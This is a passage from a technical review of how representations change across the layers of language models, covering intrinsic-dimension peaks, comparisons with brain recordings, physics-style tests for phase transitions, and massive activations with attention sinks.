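The studies differ in how they average over tokens, which may explain part of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues also point to differences in how the studies tested for meaning. Valeriani and colleagues used a classifier that labels a point by its nearest neighbours, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained probes, which can learn to ignore irrelevant coordinates.

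An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose a concept shifts one coordinate by 2 and nothing else affects that coordinate. A linear probe can then classify every point correctly. Suppose also that 30 other coordinates vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 3. Among 10,000 points, a point's nearest neighbour will share its label only slightly more often than chance, because those 30 coordinates largely determine the distances. If only two other coordinates vary, the nearest neighbour will almost always share the label. The linear probe works equally well in both cases, but a nearest-neighbour classifier works only when the dimension is low.

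Both teams could therefore be right. A concept might become readable at the peak, where the model represents many features at once, and then dominate the distances between representations in the valley, where fewer features vary. Testing this hypothesis would require using both kinds of classifier on the same layers of the same models. The two teams also studied mostly different kinds of network, so differences between images and language could explain some of the disagreement.

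### Exam questions before and after the peak

Doimo and colleagues' experiments support the distinction between a concept that is readable and one that dominates the distances. They gave Llama and Mistral models 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects in which the model answers A, B, C or D. They compared three conditions: the question alone, the question after up to five solved examples (few-shot learning), and the question alone in a model they had fine-tuned (trained further) on such questions.

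In Llama 3 8B, the dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention module to a maximum around layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers. The maximum was 14 for the question alone, 16.5 with five examples and 21 in the fine-tuned model. The team also used an algorithm to find clusters, which are regions where the points are especially dense. With examples in the prompt, there were 60 to 70 clusters in the first half of the network and only 10 to 20 after layer 16.

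The early clusters corresponded to subjects. Doimo and colleagues measured how closely the two matched with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. With five examples, the index reached 0.82 at about layer 3 or 4, where 75 of the 77 clusters had more than 80% of their questions from one subject. Without examples or fine-tuning, the index stayed below 0.27. The grouping by subject was therefore clearest about 12 layers before the dimension peak.

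Clusters of questions with the same answer appeared after the peak, mainly in the fine-tuned model. Between layers 20 and 30 of that model, a few large clusters contained more than 70% of the questions, and within each, over 90% of the questions had the same answer letter. The index for answers rose sharply in the middle of the network to about 0.25. When the original model received five examples instead of fine-tuning, the index stayed below 0.05, although its answers were about as accurate. The output matrix, which is a linear map, could recover the answer in both cases, but the answer was the main influence on distances between representations only after fine-tuning. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the two conditions were much more alike, with an index of about 0.45 after fine-tuning and 0.35 to 0.40 with examples.

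A network can also reorganise its clusters without a dimension peak. Llama 2 7B had no peak, but its clusters changed in the same two stages as those of the other models. Someone using only intrinsic dimension to find the transition would have missed it in this model.

Fine-tuning changed the later layers most. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity between the original and fine-tuned representations fell most steeply between layers 13 and 17. Because chat models learn to refuse through further training, refusal might also depend mainly on changes to later layers. But this is only a suggestion, because Doimo and colleagues trained their models only to choose answer letters.

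### Comparing layers with the human brain

Researchers can also test what the peak layers encode by comparing them with recordings of brain activity. They record volunteers listening to stories in a scanner, give the same stories to a language model, and fit a linear map from one layer's vectors to the activity at each point in the brain. The layer's score is the correlation between the activity this map predicts for new stories and the actual activity. Middle layers usually score best, even though the last layer is the best at predicting the next word.

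Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used recordings of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. Across the layers of four models, the correlation between intrinsic dimension and brain score ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. In OPT-1.3B, the brain score was highest at layer 17, where the error in predicting the next token from a layer's vectors also began to fall sharply. In Pythia, the change was more gradual. The correlation also depended on how dimension was measured. For Pythia, it was 0.90 with GRIDE but −0.05 with the participation ratio, which counts directions of variance.

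Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello extended the comparison to six language models, three speech models and recordings from electrodes on nine people's brains. For language models, the rank correlation between dimension and brain score was 0.88 with the scanner data and 0.83 with the electrodes. For speech models, it was only 0.40 and 0.29. The layer with the highest dimension was usually within one layer of the best layer for predicting brain activity, and never more than five layers away. In Pythia 6.9B, the peak moved during training before settling at layer 13, which was also the best layer for the scanner data. The two layers are therefore unlikely to coincide merely because both tend to lie near the middle of a network.

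The team then asked whether high dimension makes a layer useful. They assigned each word a random vector and passed it through a random nonlinear function, which produced high-dimensional representations with no learned knowledge of language. The brain score levelled off at about 0.04 once the dimension passed 150. The best layers of the trained models scored above 0.1 with a lower dimension. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning many features of language and doesn't by itself explain the match with the brain.

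They also fine-tuned the speech model WavLM so that its layer 9 better predicted the scanner recordings. The layer's brain score rose, and so did its dimension and the amount of meaning that probes could read from it. But fine-tuning can change many things at once, so the experiment can't show that one computation is responsible for the rise in both dimension and readable meaning. The fine-tuning also changed how high the dimension was at one layer, not which layer had the peak.

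With other brain data, the layers that predict best come just after the peak. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. They ran captions of the photographs through language models and used the models' representations to predict activity in parts of the visual system that respond to faces, bodies and places. In the two best models, both fine-tuned to represent the meaning of whole texts, prediction was most accurate immediately after the last phase of high dimension.

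The best layer also depended on the comparison. When Bavaresco and colleagues asked which photographs produced similar brain activity, the model Qwen3 Embedding matched the regions for faces and bodies best at layer 24 and the region for places best at layer 31. The other model, KaLM Embedding, matched the region for places best at layer 46, well after its best match for faces and bodies. So even within one model and one set of captions, different kinds of information were most prominent at different depths.

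### A later switch from context to prediction

None of these studies shows directly where a model stops gathering information from its input and begins to form its answer. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing vectors inside Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models completed sentences such as "Two months from January is" for 144 combinations of month and interval, and answered between 70% and 95% of them correctly.

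In one intervention, Haim and McNamee changed the vector of the input token "January" at a single layer by adding the average vector for "February" minus the average for "January". If the model still relied on that token, its answer should shift from March to April. In the other, they changed the vector of the last token, from which the model computes its answer. They added the average vector for prompts that the model answered with "April" minus the average for prompts that it answered with "March".

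They measured the effect using logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. If $\gamma$ is the original answer and $\gamma'$ the new one, the effect is

$$C(\gamma,\gamma') = [\ell_{\text{after}}(\gamma') - \ell_{\text{after}}(\gamma)] - [\ell_{\text{before}}(\gamma') - \ell_{\text{before}}(\gamma)]$$

where $\ell$ is a logit. Suppose March scores 10 and April 6 before the intervention, and March scores 7 and April 9 after it. The difference has gone from −4 to 2, so the effect is 6. An intervention that does nothing has an effect of 0.

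Changing the month in the input worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the last token worked in the last third. The switch was sharp in all three models. It also appeared when the researchers changed the interval instead of the month, and in similar tasks with days of the week and hours of the clock.

The way attention works suggests that the switch marks the end of information transfer from "January" to the last token. Changing the vector of "January" can affect the answer only if a later layer still carries information from that token to the last one. Similarly, a probe at the last token can read a concept only once attention has brought the relevant information there, or once the model has computed the concept from information already there. A concept might therefore seem to form suddenly at the last token when it was already readable elsewhere in the prompt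 many layers earlier.

The geometry changed less sharply than the effects of the interventions. Haim and McNamee measured dimension with the participation ratio, using Wikipedia passages that all ended in a full stop. At the full stop, the dimension rose and fell in the early layers, then became stable well before the switch. For tokens that differed between passages, the dimension curves were broad and often had several peaks. After the switch, in the late layers, tokens whose vectors pointed in similar directions gradually led to more similar predictions. Interventions that changed only the direction of the last token's vector also worked in these layers, while changing only its length had almost no effect. The comparison between the dimension measurements and the interventions is indirect because they used different texts.

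Results for Llama 3 8B and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, both with 32 layers, show how far apart the various changes lie.

| Change | Input | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest clusters by subject | Exam questions with five examples | 3–4 | 0.1 |
| Dimension peak | General text | about 7–20 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Maximum dimension | Exam questions | about 16 | 0.5 |
| Clusters by answer, after fine-tuning | Exam questions | 20–30 | 0.6–0.9 |
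| Switch from input to prediction | Calendar arithmetic | about 21 | 0.7 |

If a safety concept became readable at layer 19 of such a model, it would be inside the dimension peak for general text, at the end of the sharp drop for exam questions, and two layers before the switch to prediction. A researcher who waited until after seeing the probe results to pick which change to compare them with could almost always find a match.

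Depths expressed as fractions may not carry over to larger models. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer they fitted a linear map (plus a constant) that predicts the next token, and compared the directions the maps mainly relied on. They found three phases, of which the middle one grows in proportion to the number of layers as models get deeper, while the first and last grow only slowly. The last phase should therefore begin at a greater relative depth in an 80-layer model than in a 32-layer one.

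## Can physics order parameters find a phase transition across layers?

A broad band such as the dimension peak has no exact location, and several other changes fall in or near it. Physicists have well-tested ways to distinguish a phase transition, which is a stricter kind of abrupt change, from a curve that is merely steep. If a language model passed from one phase to another at a definite depth, the same methods could establish this without labelled examples of harm or deception.

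### How a magnet loses its magnetism

A heated magnet loses its magnetism at a specific temperature. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) explains this with the Ising model, a grid of atoms whose spins point either up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way. At temperature $T$, an arrangement with energy $H$ occurs with probability proportional to $e^{-H/T}$, so the spins mostly align at low temperatures and point at random at high ones.

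The magnetisation, $m$, is the average of all the spins. It is the order parameter, the quantity whose value distinguishes the two phases. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies. On an infinite square grid, $m$ is zero above a critical temperature and non-zero below it.

The susceptibility measures how strongly the magnetisation responds to a weak external field. Physicists can compute it without applying a field, because a magnet that responds strongly also fluctuates strongly by itself. For a grid with $L$ spins on each side, Dolfi, Gukelberger and colleagues (2014), in *A model project for reproducible papers*, use

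$$\chi = \frac{L^2}{T}\left(\langle m^2\rangle - \langle |m|\rangle^2\right)$$

The bracket is the variance of the magnetisation's size over many arrangements, and $L^2$ is the number of spins. Near the critical temperature, large patches of spins flip together, so the susceptibility peaks there.

### Why one steep curve is not enough

Two imaginary magnets show why physicists vary the size of a system before they call a change a phase transition. In the "locked" magnet, all $N$ spins always point the same way. An external field $h$, measured in units of the temperature, makes "all up" more likely than "all down" by a factor of $e^{2Nh}$, so the average magnetisation is $\tanh(Nh)$. In the "block" magnet, spins are locked together in blocks of 10, but the blocks do not interact, so the average magnetisation is $\tanh(10h)$ however many blocks there are.

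| | Magnetisation | Slope at zero field, 10 spins | Slope at zero field, 1,000 spins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked magnet | $\tanh(Nh)$ | 10 | 1,000 |
| Block magnet | $\tanh(10h)$ | 10 | 10 |

With 10 spins, the two magnets are identical. With 1,000 spins, the locked magnet changes from mostly down to mostly up over a range of fields a hundred times narrower than with 10, while the block magnet's curve is unchanged. The variance of the magnetisation multiplied by the number of spins also differs. At zero field, the locked magnet's magnetisation is either +1 or −1, so its variance is 1 and the product is $N$. In the block magnet, averaging over $N/10$ independent blocks lowers the variance to $10/N$, so the product stays at 10.

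Even the locked magnet's curve is smooth for any finite $N$. Kadanoff argues that, in general, a finite system's properties follow from a finite sum of exponentials, which cannot jump. Strictly speaking, only an infinite system can have a phase transition. Real magnets contain so many atoms that the smoothing is invisible, but a network with a few dozen layers is too small for that. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a theory of how attention learns to copy, applies the same definition to neural networks and notes that finite size softens transitions. Physicists call a change that stays gradual even in an infinite system a crossover.

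Finite-size scaling uses this dependence on size as a test. Dolfi and colleagues simulated Ising grids with sides of 8 to 256 spins. In an infinite grid, the susceptibility grows near the critical temperature $T_c$ as $|T-T_c|^{-7/4}$, an exponent that *Quantum Ising Systems, Edge Modes, and Rabi Lattice* (2016) also compares with simulations. In a finite grid with side length $L$, no patch can grow larger than the grid, so the susceptibility peaks at a height proportional to $L^{7/4}$. Doubling the side should multiply the peak height by about 3.4 and halve the temperature range over which the change occurs.

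The team located the critical temperature with the ratio $\langle m^2\rangle/\langle|m|\rangle^2$, a form of the Binder cumulant. This ratio is 1 deep in the magnetic phase and about 1.57 far above the critical temperature. When the ratio is plotted against temperature, the curves for different grid sizes cross close to the critical temperature, and the crossings move towards it as the grids grow. The team used these crossings to estimate a critical temperature of 2.26934; the exact value is 2.269185. As a final check, they plotted all the ratios against $L(T-T_c)/T_c$, and the curves coincided near the critical point.

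None of these tests is possible with a single 32-layer model. A steep change over two or three layers might sharpen in larger models of the same kind, as in the locked magnet, or keep its width, as in the block magnet.

Depth also differs from temperature. An experimenter can hold a magnet at any temperature and wait for it to settle, whereas the vectors at layer 20 are computed directly from those at layer 19. Each layer also has its own weights, so a network's representations could change abruptly at one layer simply because that layer does a different job from the one before it.

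### Depth as the control parameter

Alpay and Kilictas propose that large language models go through a phase transition across depth, from a "liquid" regime, in which activity is spread widely, to a "solid" one with stable, object-like states. They use relative depth as the control parameter and compare it to cooling. Their order parameter, which they call Object Integrity, measures how unevenly a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates spreads its size over them:

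$$\Omega(h) = 1 - \frac{\lVert h\rVert_1}{\sqrt d\,\lVert h\rVert_2}$$

$\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, and $\lVert h\rVert_2$ is the vector's ordinary length. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a sum of 4 and a length of 2, so $\Omega = 1 - 4/(2\times2) = 0$. For (2, 0, 0, 0), the sum and the length are both 2, so $\Omega = 0.5$, the maximum in four dimensions. With thousands of coordinates, the maximum is close to 1, and $\Omega$ is about 0.2 for a vector of random numbers from a bell curve.

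At each layer, Alpay and Kilictas take the average of $\Omega$ as the order parameter's value and its variance as the susceptibility. They place the critical depth where the average changes most between one layer and the next:

$$\hat\gamma_c = \arg\max_{\gamma_j}\,\bigl|m(\gamma_{j+1}) - m(\gamma_j)\bigr|$$

where $\gamma_j$ is relative depth and $m$ is now the average of $\Omega$. As an alternative, they suggest the depth at which the variance is highest.

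In MiroThinker-30B, a model trained for reasoning, the average $\Omega$ rose sharply from about 0.69 to 0.90 near layer 20, a relative depth of 0.42. In an 11-billion-parameter model, it rose from about 0.63 to 0.81. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters never exceeded 0.75, which Alpay and Kilictas call a practical threshold but do not derive. For a vector with $d$ coordinates, of which $k$ are non-zero and equal in size, $\Omega = 1 - \sqrt{k/d}$, so $\Omega$ is higher when fewer coordinates are non-zero.

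| Model | Average $\Omega$ before and after the jump | Equivalent share of active coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 30B | 0.69 → 0.90 | 10% → 1% |
| 11B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 14% → 4% |
| 1B–3B | stays below 0.75 | stays above 6% |

In the two larger models, the values of $\Omega$ split into a high group and a low group, so the rise in the averages did not come from a small shift in every vector. In the smaller models, the values formed a single group. Effective rank and participation ratio also fell after the jump in the larger models. These models' representations do seem to change quickly near this depth, but calling the change a phase transition requires more evidence.

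The rule for finding the critical depth will almost always give one, because any curve that is not perfectly flat has a largest jump, even a steady rise with some measurement noise. The rule is useful for locating a transition that other evidence has established, as the susceptibility peak was for Dolfi and colleagues, but it is not evidence that a transition exists.

The variance of $\Omega$ is also a poor substitute for a susceptibility. $\Omega$ lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25 in a model of any size. The variance of a magnet's magnetisation per spin is bounded too, and the magnet's susceptibility can grow without limit only because the formula multiplies that variance by the number of spins. In a network, differences between inputs also contribute to the variance. If some vectors switched from 0.69 to 0.90 a layer or two before others, the variance would peak at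 about 0.011 when half had switched, even without collective behaviour.

Alpay and Kilictas do write down a finite-size scaling law, in which $N$ is the number of parameters:

$$m(\gamma; N) \approx N^{-\beta/\nu}\,\mathcal F\bigl((\gamma-\gamma_c)\,N^{1/\nu}\bigr)$$

Here $\beta$ and $\nu$ are positive exponents and $\mathcal F$ is one function shared by all sizes. The paper presents the law as a hypothesis and does not fit it to the data. The law predicts that the order parameter at and just before the critical depth should be smaller in larger models. But the reported value before the jump is higher in the 30B model (0.69) than in the 11B model (0.63). This is not a fair test, because the models come from different developers and differ in training as well as size. For the same reason, the lack of a jump in the small models might have nothing to do with their size.

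The paper's mathematics does not require an abrupt change either. One theorem shows that if each layer in a stretch scales certain directions down to at most $q$ times their size, the variance in those directions falls to at most $q^2$ times its previous value at each layer, apart from any noise the layers add. With $q = 0.9$, the guaranteed fall is 19% per layer, which is a steady decline with no critical layer.

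#### Would this order parameter respond to a safety concept?

Alpay and Kilictas did not test harmfulness, refusal, deception or any other safety concept. There is also no general reason for $\Omega$ to change when a concept becomes linearly accessible. Rotating all the vectors at a layer can turn (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0), which raises $\Omega$ from 0 to 0.5. A linear probe trained on the rotated vectors would do exactly as well as one trained on the originals, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives the same predictions. A single extremely large coordinate can also raise $\Omega$ when no concept is forming.

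Another of the paper's theorems helps explain why measures of overall variance could miss a safety concept. Suppose a share $p$ of the inputs is harmful, and the harmful and harmless vectors differ only in their averages, which are a distance $D$ apart. The concept then adds a variance of $p(1-p)D^2$ along one direction. In a balanced set, this is $0.25D^2$. If only 1% of the inputs are harmful, as might happen in ordinary text, it is about $0.01D^2$, or 25 times less. The concept could therefore become perfectly readable at some layer and still barely affect the covariance of general text.

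*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) describes truthfulness in terms of phases, with model size as the control parameter. It draws an analogy with superconductors, in which model size corresponds to pressure and learning rate to temperature. The paper also measures a "coupling" between reasoning and truthfulness at each layer of the Pythia models, using 16 prompts of each kind. This coupling rose with depth in the smallest models. The steepest decline was in the 1-billion-parameter model, where it fell by only about 0.005 per layer. The reported transition is a change, as models grow, in how the coupling varies with depth, so it does not identify a layer where truthfulness forms.

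### A test that could have failed

Grokking happens during training rather than across layers, but research on it shows what stronger evidence for a transition looks like. A network that groks first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied small transformers that learned to add on a clock with $p$ hours, where $p$ is prime. The study treated $p$ as the system's size and kept the network and its training recipe fixed. Its control parameter was the fraction of all possible sums used for training.

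The order parameter compares how much of the variance lies in the five strongest directions with how much lies in all the rest:

$$m = \log\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{5}p_j}{\sum_{j>5}p_j}$$

where $p_j$ is direction $j$'s share of the total variance. Bi and colleagues computed it from the network's internal vectors for sums that it had not trained on. It rises when a few directions come to dominate.

They trained 50 networks from different random starting points for each combination of clock size and training fraction. With 13 primes from 53 to 251, the change became steeper as $p$ increased. Curves of a Binder-like ratio for different primes crossed near a training fraction of 0.39, with no significant drift as $p$ grew. In a finer sweep with six primes up to 397, the crossings moved to about 0.42 and their spread shrank from 0.057 to 0.019.

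Bi and colleagues also tested whether the height of the fluctuation peak fits a phase transition or a crossover. In a phase transition the height should keep growing as a power of $p$, while in a crossover it should level off. They fitted a two-parameter curve for each and compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances accuracy against complexity. The power law scored better by 11.4 points in the broad sweep and 16.8 in the finer one. By the usual conversion, a 16.8-point difference makes the power law more than 4,000 times as well supported as the curve that levels off.

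That figure applies only to the levelling-off curve they chose. The largest prime is less than eight times the smallest, so a peak that levelled off at much larger sizes could look like a power law over this range. They also could not determine what kind of transition it was. At the largest sizes, the Binder-like ratio became negative, which suggests a discontinuous jump, but the 50 networks did not split into two groups as they should at such a jump.

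Still, Bi and colleagues say they would have rejected the transition claim if the curves had not sharpened, the crossings had drifted, the peak had levelled off, or the finer sweep had removed the shared crossing. The study of Object Integrity had no comparable conditions for failure.

A similar test across depth would need models trained on the same data with the same recipe, with several training runs at each size. For example, researchers could train models with 12, 24, 48 and 96 layers and measure the order parameter at each relative depth. In a 48-layer model, one layer is about 0.02 of the total depth, so a jump between adjacent layers cannot look narrower than that. Deeper models would show whether the jump keeps getting sharper.

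Such a family may not count as one system at different sizes. Bi and colleagues avoid width, depth and parameter count as measures of size because changing them changes the kind of model. Physicists studying untrained networks do use width as a measure of size, but they have a theory that specifies how the weights should scale as the network grows.

### Detecting change without choosing an order parameter

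Finding a good order parameter usually requires prior knowledge of the system. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) avoid this requirement by comparing the whole distribution of a model's outputs on either side of each value of a control parameter. They count any sudden shift in qualitative behaviour as a phase transition, which is a looser definition than the one physicists use.

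One measure they consider is the total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{TV} = \frac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they never produce the same text. If a model answers "True" 10% of the time and "False" 90% of the time on one side of a boundary, and the reverse on the other, the distance is $\frac12(0.8+0.8) = 0.8$. Arnold and colleagues average the distributions over a few neighbouring values on each side, compute the distance at every possible boundary, and look for peaks. For most of their results, they use a closely related measure of how well an ideal classifier could tell which side a text came from.

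In their simplest experiment, they asked the models whether a number was larger than 42 and varied the number. Mistral-7B-Instruct and a chat-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had a clear peak at 42, but the corresponding base models, which had no such tuning, did not.

A peak can also have a trivial cause. When the prompt was just a number, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer uses one token for numbers just below 2021 and two for numbers from 2021 upwards.

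Arnold and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Pythia 70M had peaks at about 0.02 and 0.5. The higher-temperature peak also appeared in a simple model that picks words by frequency alone, with no interactions between words, so they think "crossover" describes it better than "phase transition".

In comparisons of copies of a model saved during training, some peaks came from a single copy whose outputs differed from those before and after it. Averaging over six copies on each side made these outliers much less prominent. A single unusual layer could similarly create a false boundary in a comparison across layers.

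#### What would the method need across layers?

Arnold and colleagues' method measures the distance between distributions of text, whose probabilities a language model can compute exactly. The probabilities of a layer's vectors are unknown. For such data, the team suggests training a classifier to estimate the distance. A researcher could train one to distinguish vectors in the layers before a boundary from those in the layers after it.

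However, such a classifier might succeed at every boundary between layers. If the average vector moves by five standard deviations along some direction from one layer to the next, a simple threshold identifies the correct layer 99% of the time, even if nothing about the concepts has changed. If this happened at every boundary, the distance would be close to 1 throughout the network, with no peak. The researcher could centre, rescale or rotate the vectors first, but deciding which differences to remove requires much of the judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

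Another option is to apply the model's output matrix to every layer and compare the resulting next-token predictions. Applying the same processing to two distributions cannot increase distances of this type, so decoding cannot create a difference between two identical layers. But decoding can hide information that the output matrix does not use.

Decoding can also make a gradual change look sudden, because the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, responds most strongly when two tokens have nearly equal logits. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related problem during training, where an order parameter that combined a model's predictions with the geometry of its token vectors jumped sharply. When the token vectors are fixed, their geometry cannot change, so the jump must come entirely from the softmax. To check for this problem across layers,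 a researcher could test whether the logits themselves jump.

Even a well-designed version of the method would show only that the network's representations had changed. The researcher would still need labelled examples to link a peak to harmfulness or deception.

### Order and chaos in deep networks

Physicists have a precise theory of critical behaviour in deep networks, but it mostly concerns untrained networks with random weights. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) studied how two different inputs change as they pass through many random layers. In the ordered phase, which occurs when the weights are small, their representations become more and more alike until the network responds to every input in the same way. If the weights are large, the network is in the chaotic phase, and even very similar inputs drift apart.

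The boundary depends on how a layer changes the correlation between two nearly identical inputs. In a very wide network, the relevant quantity is

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\int \phi'\bigl(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\bigr)^2\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ sets the variance of the weights, $\phi'$ is the slope of the function that each neuron applies to its input, and $q^*$ is the variance at which that input settles. A small difference between the correlation and 1 is multiplied by $\chi_1$ at each layer, so it shrinks if $\chi_1 < 1$ and grows if $\chi_1 > 1$. In the ordered phase, differences fade over a typical depth of

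$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\ln\chi_1}$$

The depth scale $\xi$ is about 9.5 layers for $\chi_1 = 0.9$ and about 99.5 for $\chi_1 = 0.99$, and it becomes infinite at $\chi_1 = 1$. Schoenholz and colleagues found that they could train networks only if the depth was not much greater than $\xi$. They showed that even a tiny amount of dropout, which switches off random neurons, removes the critical point.

Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, carried out finite-size scaling for this transition. Their order parameter $\rho$ is 1 minus the correlation between the vectors for two inputs, and their measure of size is the network's width $n$. At the critical point, they averaged 10,000 random networks for each of several widths between 50 and 400. The results followed

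$$\rho^{(\ell)} \simeq \frac1n\, f\!\left(\frac{\ell}{n}\right)$$

so plotting $n\rho$ against $\ell/n$ put the curves for different widths on top of one another, as the rescaled curves for different magnets had been.

In this theory, the control parameter is the variance of the weights, and depth plays the role of time. The critical point is therefore a property of the whole network, not a layer within it. In a very wide critical network, $\rho$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/\ell$, halving whenever the depth doubles, so no single layer marks a transition.

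Later work uses other control parameters but treats depth in the same way. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, mixed two kinds of neuron and varied the proportion of each. The variance of the signal stayed constant across layers at a critical proportion and collapsed or grew at others. After training, networks near the critical proportion performed best on two small-image datasets. For transformers, *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) derives a sharp transition in the limit of infinitely long inputs. As the variance of the attention weights rises past a critical value, each token goes from attending almost equally to all the others to concentrating on very few of them.

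Song, Li and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to trained language models in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. They first removed tokens with unusually large vectors, which could otherwise dominate both of their measures. At every layer, they then measured how far a document's average vector lies from those of other documents, relative to the spread of its own tokens, and computed the participation ratio of the document's token vectors. These two numbers give the document's position on a map at each layer, so the document traces a path across the map as it moves through the network.

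The study compared eight trained models, with 28 to 48 layers, to 156 networks with random weights in their layers. Most of the random networks moved towards one of two extremes. In one, the representations of a document's tokens become almost identical, and in the other, different documents become hard to tell apart. All the trained models entered a small region between these extremes, at a median relative depth of 0.11, and stayed there. In these models, documents became easier to distinguish, rapidly in the early layers and slowly afterwards. The participation ratio rose slightly and then declined gradually.

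Song and colleagues interpret one change as a phase transition, but it happens during training. They found that as Pythia-1.4B trained, paths near the central region began to converge. They define a phase by where a path ends up, so a trained model does not change phase partway through its layers. On this account, a safety concept that first became readable at layer 15 of 32 would do so long after the model had entered the central region, and the phase boundary would not help locate the concept.

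## Can a sharp transition appear when no concept is forming?

Song and colleagues had good reason to leave out tokens with unusually large vectors. In most language models, the first token's vector suddenly becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others at an early layer. Several geometric measures change sharply at the same layer, whatever the text is about.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

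The growth comes from a few coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a common definition, under which a coordinate's value is a massive activation if its size is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median. Massive activations usually appear on the first token and sometimes on full stops or line breaks.

They tend to occur together with attention sinks. In each attention head, the weights that a token gives to itself and to earlier tokens must add up to 1, even when nothing earlier is relevant. In that case, most of the weight goes to the first token, which every later token can see. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

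The first token attends only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on anything later in the prompt and cannot encode whether the prompt is harmful. In models that begin every prompt with the same marker, this vector is identical for a request to bake a cake and a request to build a bomb. A massive activation in this vector may affect how the model processes the request, but it contains no information about the request.

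### How one long vector collapses the entropy

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues gave 7,500 school maths problems to six models and measured, at each layer, the first token's norm (the length of its vector), the matrix entropy of the prompt's tokens, and the share of attention heads that were sinks. A head counted as a sink if it gave the first token at least 30% of its attention on average. When the norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, the entropy collapsed and most heads became sinks. The correlation between layer-to-layer changes in norm and in entropy averaged −0.9 across models.

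The entropy stayed low through the middle layers and recovered near the output, a pattern known as a compression valley. Within a given model, the valley always started at the same layer, which was layer 5 in Pythia 410M. The results were very similar for code, ordinary prose and harder maths problems.

The team proved that a long enough first vector must cause this collapse. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$ measure how well the others line up with the first, from 0 if they are all perpendicular to it to 1 if they are all parallel. The largest singular value of the prompt's matrix then satisfies

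$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R$$

The proof is short. $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest value that the tokens' squared projections onto any one direction can add up to, and for the direction of the first token they add up to exactly $M + \alpha R$. Since the squared singular values sum to $M + R$, the strongest direction's share is at least

$$p = \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}, \qquad c = \frac{M}{R}$$

The entropy is highest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, where $r$ is the matrix's rank. This gives the bound

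$$H \leq -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

If a prompt has 20 tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the rank is 20 and the entropy is at its maximum, $\ln 20$, or about 3.0 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Stretching the first vector until $c = 100$, with $\alpha = 0$, makes $p$ equal to 100/101. The three terms of the bound are then 0.010, 0.046 and 0.029, so the entropy is at most 0.085 nats. Because $c$ is a ratio of squared lengths, the first vector needs to be only about 44 times as long as each of the others, a much smaller ratio than in many trained models.

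The last token's vector has not changed, so a probe that reads it would do as well at an entropy of 0.085 as at 3.0.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the mechanism in Llama 3 8B by removing the first MLP's contribution to the first token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The first token's norm stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, and no attention sinks formed, although at least 85% of heads normally become sinks. The massive activation therefore causes the collapse in this model.

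The process differs in other models. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in more than one stage, and removing one stage only partly prevents the collapse. In Gemma 7B, all the vectors start out long, then all but the first shrink. In some models, preventing the compression did not remove the sinks.

### What triggers the jump?

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced massive activations to one layer in each of ten models, including layer 2 in Mistral 7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector is about as long as the others until layer 7, where it grows several hundredfold. The residual stream carries this large vector to later layers. The jump occurred at the same layer for maths, logic, common-sense questions and open-ended text, and for prompts of about 10 to more than 1,000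 tokens. A strong attention sink appeared one layer later, because attention comes before the MLP within each layer.

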